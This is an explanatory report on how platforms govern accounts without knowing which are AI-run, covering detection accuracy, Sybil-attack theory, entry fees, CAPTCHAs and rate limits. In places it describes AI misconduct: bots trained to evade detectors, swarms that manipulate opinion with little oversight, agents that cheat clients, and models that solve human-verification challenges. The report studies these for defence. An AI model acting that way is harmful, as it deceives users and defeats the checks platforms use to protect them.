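# Governing online platforms without knowing which accounts are run by AI

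## Why a platform may be unable to tell who runs an account

On social networks, forums, review sites and marketplaces, users can see an account's name, picture and record of posts or votes, but not who runs it. Spammers, vote-riggers and propagandists have always exploited this. Platforms have mostly responded by looking for signs of automation and banning the accounts that showed them. They have often also made new users solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

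That approach has become less effective now that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can write like ordinary users. A platform can instead adopt author-neutral rules, such as a daily cap on posts or a joining fee, which apply equally whether a person or an AI runs the account. These rules also burden honest users, so whether they are justified depends partly on how badly detection now works and on what the platform is trying to detect.

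### Three questions inside "is it a bot?"

Calling an account a "bot" mixes up three separate questions: authorship (whether an AI wrote the text), responsibility (whether a person answers for what the account does) and number (how many accounts one operator controls). An operator is the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts, by hand or through AI. Three ordinary cases show that answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

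| Case | Did AI write the text? | Does a person answer for the account? | How many accounts does the operator control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person posts text that an AI drafted | Yes | Yes | One |
| An AI agent posts for an owner named on its profile | Yes | Yes, the owner | One |
| One person runs 500 accounts under invented names | Perhaps not | Not visibly | 500 |

A test for AI-written text will flag a person who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post in a second language, though few platforms have much reason to mind. The same test will miss a person who runs 500 accounts if that person types every word. The harm in that case comes from the number of accounts, because readers see 500 apparent strangers agreeing and take them for a crowd. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one operator poses as many independent participants.

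The social network X faced all three matters in the summer of 2026. In July it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, objected to "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop". X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, as Montti (2026) described in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. A month later the company opened an interface that lets brands run their own automated response agents, which Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*. Both kinds of account answer people with machine-written text. The clearest difference is that a known business is responsible for the brand's agent, so in practice X seems to distinguish accounts more by who is responsible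 for them than by whether a person writes the text.

In the same week of August, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which were posting against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. A reader who correctly judged all of those 200 or so accounts to be automated would still not have known that roughly 199,800 others belonged to the same farm.

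Research on detection sometimes infers who runs an account from whether its text is AI-generated. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for accounts driven by LLMs, rests on the hypothesis that such accounts post AI-generated text, which software can tell from human writing. It scores every tweet for signs of AI authorship and uses the average, extremes and spread of an account's scores as key inputs for classifying the account. The inference is reasonable within limits, but heavy users of writing assistants will produce similar scores, and the scores don't measure how many accounts are behind the text.

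### How well people and software do

It has become hard to judge even whether a person or an AI wrote a post. In *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), 250 people sorted tweets on contested subjects into human-written and AI-written. Guessing at random would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 61% of the time when the AI tweets came from the standard version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 54% of the time when they came from a version adapted to social media. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 94.5% on the standard model to 49.4% on the adapted one. Accuracy also fell, from 99.9% to 71.6%, for a detector trained on output from the same model it had to recognise. A platform will seldom have that training data, because the account's operator has no reason to share the model.

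The test was hard in some respects, since the English-language posts were short and the judges saw no profile or posting history. Dawkins and her co-authors expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, and they recommend combining text with evidence about accounts and networks. Generators and detectors have both changed since then, and it isn't obvious which has improved more.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied whole accounts using data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted positions on four public issues, such as a wealth tax, and had learned by trial and error to spread their message while avoiding a software detector. Participants reported suspected bots each day and could earn a bonus for accuracy,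 but only 86 participants took an active part.

The researchers pooled the reports, giving more weight to the more accurate reporters. Two thirds of the accounts the crowd then named were bots (a precision of 0.67), and it named about half of the bots (a recall of 0.51). Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Participants did not measurably improve over the five days, though they got no feedback on their reports. Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Of those reported once, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those reported four times.

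Ready-made software did worse than the crowd on overall accuracy. The best detector, BotBuster, classified 56% of accounts correctly, barely better than the 51% scored by a detector that labelled every account a bot. The detectors improved a good deal after the researchers retrained them on labelled accounts from the experiment. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, one LLM-based detector rose from 0.48 to 0.75, and combining software with human reports beat either alone. But retraining needs confirmed examples from the same campaign, so it can help a platform clean up an operation that has been running for a while and is much less useful against a new one.

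Published accuracy figures for bot detectors may be too high. A review, *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), warns that standard benchmarks often inflate performance through random sampling, which draws the training and test accounts from the same collection, so they share the same habits. The review calls for harder tests, such as training on data from an old election and testing on current discussion, or training on X and testing on Mastodon, another social network. Detectors often fail such tests as bot personas change.

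Platforms still detect clumsy automation, which remains common, and remove it in bulk. The evidence is discouraging mainly about operators who adapt, and platforms have the most reason to worry about them.

### A million accounts

Even a very good detector wrongly flags many human accounts as AI when most accounts are human. Suppose a platform has one million accounts, of which 50,000 (5%) are run by AI and 950,000 by humans.

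| | Strong detector | Weaker detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI accounts it catches | 99% | 60% |
| Share of humans it wrongly flags | 1% | 5% |
| AI accounts flagged | 49,500 | 30,000 |
| Humans flagged | 9,500 | 47,500 |
| Share of all flags that fall on humans | 16% | 61% |
| AI accounts missed | 500 | 20,000 |

In general, if a fraction *p* of accounts are AI, and a detector flags a fraction *d* of them and a fraction *f* of human accounts, the share of flags that fall on humans is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. This share depends heavily on *p*. If only 1% of accounts were AI, the strong detector would flag 9,900 AI accounts and 9,900 human ones, so half of its flags would be wrong.

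Even the weaker detector in the table performs better than BotBuster did in the experiment above. BotBuster caught 60% of the bots, but its precision implies that it also flagged nearly half of the humans it scored. At those rates, it would flag about 460,000 people on the imaginary platform, and 94% of its flags would be wrong. A platform would instead raise the threshold for flagging an account until false flags fell to a tolerable level, but it would then miss more AI accounts.

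Appeals are of limited help because whoever reviews one must also judge whether an AI runs the account, and an AI can write a convincing appeal. Errors can also compound when a detector learns from its own past decisions. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* describes the risk that such a detector will train on its false positives and end up suppressing legitimate minority voices.

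### What happened to Digg

Digg is the closest example of a platform giving up. Founded in 2004, it let users submit links and vote on them, and at its peak drew around 40 million visitors a month. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit. The new version opened to the public on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), and closed two months later.

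*Digg Relaunch Fails*, a Slashdot post by sdinfoserv (2026), quotes a letter in which Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained why the company could no longer trust that votes and comments were real. Search-engine spammers arrived within hours of the relaunch because links from Digg still counted in Google's rankings. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough."

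This is the company's own account of its failure. Singh (2026), in *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, reported that besides bots, Mezzell blamed a failure to find product-market fit against established platforms. A larger and healthier site might have survived the same surge of bots. Still, the false accounts could harm Digg without persuading anyone, because the site ranked links by votes and nobody could tell which votes to count.

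Digg came back in May 2026 as an aggregator of AI news that follows 1,000 researchers, investors and media figures chosen through their connections on X. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* pointed out that Rose, by then chief executive, did not explain how the new site would keep bots out. A chosen list presumably gives a flood of new accounts much less to influence, though it also gives ordinary users much less say.

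### The threat of AI swarms

As far as Digg's letter shows, its intruders were mostly after money. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is about politics. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can operate across platforms. The paper separates what has already happened from its predictions, and the two deserve different weight.

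In laboratory experiments, LLMs have shifted people's deep-seated beliefs, and in other experiments people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of web domains with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them as training data. However, researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand and in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content.

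The AI swarm is a projection. Schroeder and colleagues expect that a single adversary could run thousands of AI personas, join many communities at once, and give each the impression that a majority already agrees. They also foresee coordinated harassment that looks spontaneous, and a loss of trust that drives people into closed groups or back towards celebrities and official badges. They say much depends on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated engagement, and that growing public scepticism may blunt the effects. The 2016 operation is a good reason not to judge influence by the number of accounts, but it is weaker evidence about systems that can test and revise their messages continuously, far faster than the agency's staff could.

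Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to watch continuously for suspicious coordination, though this is evidence of how many actors are behind a set of accounts more than of who or what writes the posts. They concede that genuine grassroots campaigns can look coordinated too. They describe defence as a persistent arms race and aim to make manipulation costlier and riskier rather than prevent it altogether. Platforms may also be unwilling to look for fake accounts, since these can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

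### Rules that do not need the answer

An author-neutral rule pursues the same aim without requiring the platform to determine who or what wrote a message. For example, a platform could limit every account to 20 messages a day to strangers. This would not affect the person with the AI-drafted post or a disclosed agent that stays within the limit. But the operator with 500 accounts could still send 500 times the limit in total, so whether such a rule does any good depends on how expensive it is to have that many accounts.

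Three measures serve to compare the designs, and detection itself can be held to them.

A measure's effect on privacy depends on what users must reveal, to whom, and whether anyone can use it to link their activity in different places. A passport check reveals a great deal, unlike a cap on posts, which reveals nothing new. Schroeder and colleagues note that real-identity policies may endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who rely on anonymity. Continuous detection also reduces privacy because the platform must monitor how everyone behaves.

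A rule can exclude legitimate users or burden some more than others. A rule that requires identity documents shuts out the millions of people online who have none, and a fee that is trivial for some users may keep others away. Detection excludes people by mistake, and Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors of AI text may wrongly flag some demographic groups, or people with different language skills, more often than others. People who are not fluent in the language of a conversation are also among those with the most to gain from AI writing help.

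Resistance to a well-funded operator is how well a rule holds up when the person breaking it can pay. The basic quantity is account cost, which is what an operator spends to obtain and keep one usable account. With a budget *B* and an account cost *c*, an operator can run *B*/*c* accounts, so $10,000 buys 100,000 accounts at ten cents each or 500 at $20. A rule resists well if it raises *c* steeply for someone who wants many accounts, or reduces what each extra account can accomplish, without doing the same to someone who wants only one. Detection of AI text does poorly by this standard because adapting a model cost Dawkins and colleagues between 3 cents and $26, and an operator can spread that expense over all its accounts.

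## What theory says about cheap accounts

The number of accounts an operator can buy on a given budget depends on what each account costs. Twenty years before chatbots became common, researchers were already studying how far a system can raise that cost. Most of their models apply to AI accounts with little change, because they depend on what an operator can spend and gain, regardless of whether a person or an AI runs the accounts. However, some of the models' assumptions fit a modern platform much better than others.

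### Telling one participant from many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave the attack its name, Douceur considered networks of computers that store copies of one another's files. Keeping copies on three machines offers little protection if one party controls all three, and a member of the network sees only names and messages, not the machines behind them. Douceur asked how a member could tell whether two names belonged to different parties.

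Without a trusted body to vouch for newcomers, a member can test them itself. The only useful test is a task that one party could not perform twice at once, such as a computing puzzle with a time limit. But a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest member can pass as ρ members, so a puzzle that an old phone can manage will hardly slow a data centre. And unless all the tests happen at the same moment, a party can pass any number of them in turn, each under a new name, so a single machine could open 1,440 accounts a day with a one-minute puzzle.

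Members can also accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. But a party that gets that many of its own names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of invented ones. Also, if honest members check names at different times, even a machine with little computing power can show a different name to each group of them.

Douceur concluded that an open system can prevent Sybil attacks only if all members have nearly equal resources, all of them check every name at the same time, and each name needs more members to vouch for it than there are dishonest members. He thought these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They certainly don't hold on a social network, which people join at all hours and with all sorts of equipment.

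A platform run by a company escapes Douceur's argument only if the company can vouch that each account belongs to a different party. A company that gives an account to any working email address can't do that. It is relying on email providers, which never undertook to give each person only one address. Douceur warned about this kind of unspoken reliance. His example was a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses. It stood to lose much of its protection if an unrelated proposal to make those addresses more private was adopted.

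*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification by a trusted authority was the most commonly cited solution, because nothing else could eliminate the attack completely. It also pointed out that Douceur didn't explain how an authority could make sure each party gets only one identity, which a platform would need to know to use this solution.

The result also concerns complete prevention, and a platform may accept partial prevention. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) proposed using the social network to limit the influence of fake participants. An attacker can create accounts freely but has a limited number of real ties to honest people, so the fake accounts are poorly connected to everyone else. That protection would weaken if AI personas could befriend honest people in large numbers.

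### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

Even an operator with one account at a time can cause trouble by misbehaving, dropping the name and coming back under another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else. In one of its examples, an impostor deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Many members stopped posting once they found out. The group then had a coordinator verify that members were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

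Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period, players meet at random in pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is in the left-hand column.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

At the end of each period, new players replace a share α of the existing ones, so at α = 0.1 a player stays for ten periods on average. Everyone can see the full record of each name, but not who is behind it. An average payoff of 1 per period means full cooperation, and 0 means none.

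When names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who defects gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next period, so anyone who is likely to stay does better by cooperating. When players can change names freely, a defector can escape the punishment by taking a new name, because others cooperate with newcomers.

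Friedman and Resnick considered a much harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever after a single defection by anybody. In theory this sustains full cooperation, but in practice one malicious player or one accidental defection would end it. Making the punishment temporary doesn't solve this, because in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every period.

A convention called "paying your dues" does survive. A newcomer cooperates with established players, who sometimes defect in return. At α = 0.1, the established players need to do so in about 58% of periods. A newcomer can then expect a payoff of about −0.05 in the first period, while an established player expects about 1.06. The difference is 1.11, and a player has a 90% chance of still being there next period, so a player who starts again loses 1 on average, which exactly cancels the gain from defecting.

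When an established player exploits a newcomer, the two get a total of 1 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. These losses reduce the average payoff per player to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.947 at α = 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that, for α below 0.3, no equilibrium gives an appreciably higher average. They call this average the stable value, meaning the highest average payoff that players in a large population can sustain when mistakes are rare but still occur.

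In the proof, established players must do better than newcomers by enough to make starting over unattractive, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players, as the dues do. Schemes that limit newcomers to low stakes until they have a record are less efficient, which is an argument against the probation periods that many platforms use.

Newcomers bear all of the 5% loss, and the loss grows with turnover, to 14% at α = 0.25. Real dues tend to be milder than those in the model. On eBay, for example, a new buyer may wait for a cheque to clear before the seller ships the goods, and a new seller may have to accept lower prices.

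Two premises of Friedman and Resnick's model look weak once AI runs accounts. The first is that each player has one name at a time, so working off a newcomer's dues takes up the player's own time, but an operator can have software take 500 accounts through their first weeks together. The second is that the gain from a defection is always 1, however good the player's record is, whereas Yu et al. objected to defences based on past behaviour because a fake participant can behave well for a while and then do far more damage than its earlier contributions were worth.

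*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) makes this objection precise for AI agents that sell services. In its model, a better reputation brings an agent more business. On each unit of business, the agent can either earn an honest fee *f* every period or steal a share θ once and start again with a poor reputation. If the agent values next period's income at β times this period's, the honest fees are worth *f*/(1 − β) in total. When reputations change slowly and the agent has no deposit to lose, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting whenever θ exceeds *f*/(1 − β).

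Gatta and colleagues use an honest fee of 0.06 and a stealable share of 0.7 in their simulations. With these values, the honest stream is worth 1.2 at β = 0.95, which is more than the stealable share, so a good reputation keeps the agent honest. If β falls to 0.9, the stream is worth only 0.6, and the best-regarded agents have the most reason to cheat. This is a theoretical result with no market data behind it, but it suggests that reputation will work worst on operators who expect to lose their accounts soon anyway.

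### Entry fees, and one name per person

Friedman and Resnick's simplest alternative to dues is a fee for each new name. This would work well if everyone valued money equally. At α = 0.1, a fee of about 1.11 would remove any gain from defecting and returning under a new name, while membership would be worth 10 over an average stay. Members could then trust newcomers from the start.

Fees are a problem because people don't value money equally. Suppose poor players feel the full value of a fee and wealthy players feel one hundredth of it.

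| | Poor player | Wealthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime benefit of membership | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from one defection | 1 | 1 |
| Felt cost of a fee of 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Felt cost of a fee of 111 | 111 | 1.11 |

To deter a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1, the fee must exceed 100, or about 111 after allowing for the one-in-ten chance that the player was about to leave anyway. A poor player will not pay more than 10 to join, so a fee high enough to deter the rich excludes the poor. At any fee the poor will pay, the rich feel a loss of only 0.1 or less each time they cheat. Sharing the fees among members would reduce the burden, but people would then stay just to collect, and anyone who expected a short stay would lose money.

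The example applies best to operators who cheat for something other than money, such as influence or amusement, for which a rich player will happily pay. Someone who spams for profit compares the fee with what the account will earn. If an account earns 50 cents before the platform closes it, a $1 fee makes the business unprofitable however rich the spammer is. Fees should therefore work better against the search-engine spammers who targeted Digg than against a government that wants to sway an election.

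Friedman and Resnick preferred a different remedy they called once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person one identifier, unconnected to the person's real name, for each "arena", such as an auction site or a family of support groups. People may still use ordinary names, but others will treat those names with suspicion. Anyone who uses the special identifier in effect promises not to come back as somebody else. The mild rule for permanent names then works again, the stable value returns to 1, and nobody is too poor to take part.

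The intermediary need not learn which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explained this with an envelope and carbon paper. A woman writes her chosen identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that it has not served her before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. She now has a certified identifier that the intermediary has never seen. She should wait a while before using it, because the timing may otherwise reveal that it is hers. Encryption can achieve the same result electronically, and modern credentials build on related methods.

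The scheme's weak point is the intermediary's check that it has not served the same person before. To make this check, the intermediary must be able to tell people apart, as must the authority that Douceur found indispensable but did not explain how to build. A determined person could also collect several identifiers by borrowing other people's real identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, but that was a guess, and people's willingness probably depends on how much a borrower offers.

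Somebody also has to decide how large an arena should be, because the cryptography doesn't settle that. If an arena covers every auction site, a cheat can't start over on another one. But a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys may not want customers to connect the two, and someone in an Alcoholics Anonymous group has even stronger reasons to keep that record separate from others. A wider arena makes people more accountable but less private.

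### One-off costs and recurring costs

An operator who wants lasting influence has to keep accounts as well as open them. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, define *C*(*s*,*T*) as the least an operator must spend to hold the influence of *s* independent participants for *T* periods. They had in mind systems such as cryptocurrencies, where anyone can join and influence depends on computing power or money. The cost has three parts: a one-off purchase, a recurring payment in each period, and the expense of coordination.

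They ask whether this cost must grow in proportion to *s* × *T*. It need not if the resource behind each participant has four properties:

- The operator can split it among any number of accounts.
- It can be pooled, in that total influence depends on the total amount held and not on how the operator divides it.
- The operator can reuse it, because what counted in this period still counts in the next.
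- The operator can transfer it from one account to another.

Money on deposit has all four properties. If each participant must hold at least *r*, an operator running *s* participants has to acquire *s* × *r* only once, because it keeps the money. Over *T* periods, the cost per participant per period is *r*/*T*, which approaches zero as *T* grows.

In the opposite case, each participant must supply the resource separately, at a limited rate, and it expires at the end of the period. The operator then has to spend at least *r* per participant per period, or at least *r* × *s* × *T* in total. Maleki and colleagues put live human participation in this class, along with work done on a particular physical device.

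Some invented prices show the difference for an operator with 1,000 accounts.

| How long the operator keeps the accounts | $10 deposit per account | Daily task costing 5 cents per account |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $10,000 | $50 |
| One week | $10,000 | $350 |
| One year | $10,000 | $18,250 |

The deposit isn't cheap, and it rises with the number of accounts but not with time. The operator may even get it back. For a campaign that lasts only the week before an election, the daily task costs far less than the deposit. The theorem describes what happens as the number of accounts and the length of time both grow very large, so it supports using recurring costs mainly against operators who intend to stay.

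One of its assumptions is that the cost of coordination grows more slowly than *s* × *T*. That assumption would have been doubtful for Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, which paid staff every month to run its accounts by hand. An operator using AI still pays for computing, but much less per account. AI has thus greatly reduced a recurring cost that platforms benefited from without having to impose it.

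Maleki and colleagues conclude from this that a system must use a resource lacking at least one of the four properties if cost is to keep pace with *s* × *T*. But lacking one is not always enough. Some voting schemes lack the pooling property because they count only the square root of what each voter spends, to limit the influence of the rich. Such a scheme rewards Sybil attacks where accounts are cheap, because 100 credits carry a weight of 10 in one account but 100 when spread over 100 accounts.

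### Whether human attention is still scarce

Live human attention looks like the ideal thing for a platform to require repeatedly, since nobody can store it or give it in two places at once. *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) describes a design in which the platform keeps sending each account short challenges that are tied to that account alone and must be solved within seconds. If one person can solve at most τ challenges in a period, then *s* accounts need at least *s*/τ people in every period. Maleki and colleagues compare this recurring requirement to paying rent.

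Thirty people tried four kinds of challenge and succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, while publicly available AI models succeeded 0% to 18% of the time. This is weak support because the models ran through standard interfaces without being adapted to the task, and many of their failures came from answering too slowly, which better hardware can fix. Their near-zero scores were on tasks that required speech, movement or continuous interaction, for which those interfaces may have been poorly suited.

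Larger tests are less reassuring. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, gave eight AI models ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on average, the next best 74%, and the weakest 9%. Success rates fell when the test also checked whether the steps leading to an answer looked right. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, reported that leading models solved some existing puzzles 80% to 100% of the time, but solved 27 new types that people found easy less than 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues designed the new puzzles around known weaknesses of AI agents and kept the ones that agents failed, which partly explains the low scores. Both studies tested models from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since.

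Once AI can pass the challenges, they measure computing power rather than attention. Maleki and colleagues class computing hardware among the resources that an operator can split, pool, reuse and transfer. Because the hardware can be reused, only the running cost recurs, and that is likely to be small for a task lasting a few seconds. They propose to keep changing the challenges, since the design needs only one type that AI still fails in any given period. Developers of AI-text detectors have to keep up with AI in the same way. A platform that adopts the scheme applies one rule to every account, but the scheme works only while the challenges can tell people from software.

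Hired labour is less damaging to the theory. *Human Challenge Oracle* and *Proof of Commitment* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) argue that an operator who hires people to solve challenges still pays for every account in every period. That is correct, but the amount the operator pays matters more than how it grows with the number of accounts. A worker who earns $12 an hour and solves a challenge every 15 seconds costs the operator 5 cents per challenge, as in the table above. At one challenge per account per day, 1,000 accounts cost $50 a day. If the platform also has a million honest users, they spend nearly 4,200 hours a day on the same challenges. At the same wage, that time is worth $50,000.

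*Scarcity Is Not Enough*, the latest of the three papers, is more cautious. Maleki and colleagues accept that people can resell verified identities, that workers can take part on someone else's behalf and that automation can raise the number of challenges each person appears to solve. They leave open how much of the guarantee still holds. On the evidence so far, live attention is still a recurring cost for operators who have to hire people to supply it, but no longer for those who can use AI instead. Even the cost of hiring people may be too low to deter a rich operator.

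The same reasoning applies to caps on activity. Maleki and colleagues point out that an operator can get round a limit attached only to an account by opening more accounts. Even a daily message allowance, which can't be carried over to the next day, is scarce only when it is tied to something the operator can't easily multiply or borrow, such as a particular device or a credential limited to one per person.

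## Limits on how much an account can do

A rate limit is a cap on how many times an account may do something in a given period. Platforms had rate limits long before chatbots, often to keep their servers running. X still gives that reason for its limits, which cover posts, direct messages, new follows and changes of email address (four an hour). These caps also restrain anyone who relies on volume, and a platform needs only a running count for each account to enforce them.

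The effect of a cap depends on which activity it limits. A cap on posting limits how much of a conversation one account can fill. A cap on reading hinders software that copies a site's content in bulk, but does nothing about fake posts. A cap on forwarding slows the spread of a message, even if everyone forwarding it is genuine. A cap on contacting strangers reduces spam and fraud in private messages, where other users can't see and report them.

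Platforms can change these limits drastically. In May 2026, X cut the allowance for accounts without a paid blue checkmark from 2,400 posts a day to 50 original posts and 200 replies, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*.

### How a token bucket works

The simplest daily cap resets at midnight, so an account limited to 50 posts a day can send 50 just before midnight and another 50 just after. A common way to avoid this is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour. Every post uses one token, and an account with an empty bucket has to wait.

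Suppose the bucket holds 10 tokens and gains one an hour. A user who has been away since yesterday has a full bucket at 6 p.m. and posts eight times, which leaves two tokens. Another token arrives at 7 p.m., and the user posts three more times, which empties the bucket. An attempt to post at 7.30 fails, but the user can post again at 8 p.m., when the next token arrives.

In any period of *t* hours, an account can post at most *b* + *rt* times. In this example, the limit is 34 posts in one day, but an account that posts at every opportunity will average only about 24 a day over a month. The platform can therefore limit bursts and long-run volume separately, using *b* for bursts and *r* for volume. X does something similar by dividing its daily limit on posts into smaller half-hourly limits.

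### Accounts multiplied by the cap

If each account is capped at *q* posts a day, an operator needs *V*/*q* accounts to send *V* posts a day. For example, sending 10,000 posts a day under a cap of 10 takes 1,000 accounts. If each account costs *c*, the operator pays *cV*/*q*. The table shows this total for 10,000 posts a day.

| Account cost | Cap of 50 a day (200 accounts) | Cap of 10 a day (1,000 accounts) |
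|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $20 | $100 |
| $1 | $200 | $1,000 |
| $20 | $4,000 | $20,000 |

Cutting the cap from 50 to 10 multiplies the operator's bill by five. Making accounts five times as expensive has the same effect without cutting the most active honest users' allowance by four fifths. If accounts cost ten cents each, an operator can get round even a very strict cap cheaply.

The cost per post also depends on how long the account lasts. A ten-cent account that lasts 30 days under a cap of 10 posts a day can send 300 posts, at about a thirtieth of a cent each. If the platform closes the account after one day, each post costs a full cent. The bot farm of 200,000 accounts that X found in August 2026 could have sent 10 million original posts a day without exceeding X's cap.

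Paid exemptions can weaken these limits. Gadget Review's *X Limits Free Users To 50 Daily Posts, 200 Replies Per Day* reported that a $3 monthly subscription lifts X's new limits. X's help page still mentions the old ceiling of 2,400 posts a day. If that ceiling applies to subscribers, an operator could replace 200 free accounts with five paid ones for $15 a month.

An obvious response is to limit how many accounts each person can open. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, suggests this but warns that the stronger ways of connecting an account to a person, such as codes sent by post or checks of government ID, are expensive and intrusive. X's *Developer Agreement* instead lets one operator run several automated accounts if they serve different purposes and don't exist to bypass limits. To enforce this, X has to work out which accounts share an operator,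 and operators who mean to break the rule will try to hide the connection.

### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

Using more accounts only partly defeats WhatsApp's forwarding limits, because they also apply to the ordinary users who pass a message on. An operator with more accounts can start a message in more places but can't raise recipients' forwarding limits.

WhatsApp began testing limits on forwarding in July 2018, after rumours of child abductions spread on WhatsApp had led to lynchings in India. Users there could forward a message to at most five chats at once, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), and the company removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. The limit elsewhere was 20, according to Fortune (2019). WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to all users in January 2019.

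In April 2020, WhatsApp added a stricter rule for messages that people had already forwarded many times. Users could forward these to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp counts a message as frequently forwarded after five forwards in a row, according to *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), a paper about a tool that lets volunteers donate their messages to researchers. The count is in the data attached to the message, so WhatsApp can apply the rule without reading the encrypted text.

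WhatsApp reported that total forwarding fell 25% worldwide after the earlier limits. About two weeks after introducing the one-chat rule, it announced a 70% drop in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). These figures don't show how many people saw or believed false stories. The 70% drop also followed a surge in forwarding at the start of the pandemic, part of which might have subsided without the rule.

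Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested the earlier limits independently in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using an epidemiological model. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections and recorded which users belonged to which groups. The Indian network was by far the largest, with about 363,000 users in 5,839 groups. They simulated a message spreading through each network. Everyone in a group that received the message was "exposed", and some of those people became "infected", meaning that they forwarded it to up to 5, 20 or 256 other groups, depending on the limit being tested.

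Melo and colleagues found that lower limits made the message take roughly ten times as long to reach everyone, and up to a hundred times as long with a limit of five instead of the original 256. But a sufficiently contagious message still reached the whole network. Most images in their data circulated for at most two days, which in India could be long enough to reach half the users.

Arithmetic shows why a forwarding limit can stop one message but only delay another. Suppose each group has 250 members besides the sender, no two groups overlap, and everyone who forwards a message sends it to as many groups as the limit allows. The table shows how many new groups receive the message from each group that has it.

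| Share of members who forward it | Limit of 20 chats | Limit of 5 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A message dies out if the number is below one. The one-chat limit therefore stops the duller message but only slows the more exciting one, which is the kind professional propagandists try to write. The delay still has some value because it gives fact-checkers time to respond. Melo and colleagues suggested using that time to switch off forwarding for suspicious messages and users, especially around elections, but someone would have to decide which ones are suspicious.

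Their simulations covered only public groups and came before the one-chat rule. Later studies haven't provided a before-and-after comparison. Only about 1% of the content that Indian and Brazilian volunteers donated for *WhatsApp Explorer* was frequently forwarded. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) nonetheless collected 1,391 viral messages from 180 people's private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Viral messages clearly still circulated under the limits, but neither study can show how many there would have been without them.

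In theory, such limits can also help when no one is spreading propaganda. *Learning through the Grapevine* (2018) models messages that change as people pass them on, and finds that limiting how widely or how far they travel can restore people's ability to learn from them.

### Messages to strangers

In October 2025, WhatsApp was preparing to test a monthly limit on messages to unknown people who don't reply, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025). The company had not decided how many messages to allow. If a user sent three messages to somebody they met at a conference, all three would count toward the limit unless that person replied, according to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies*.

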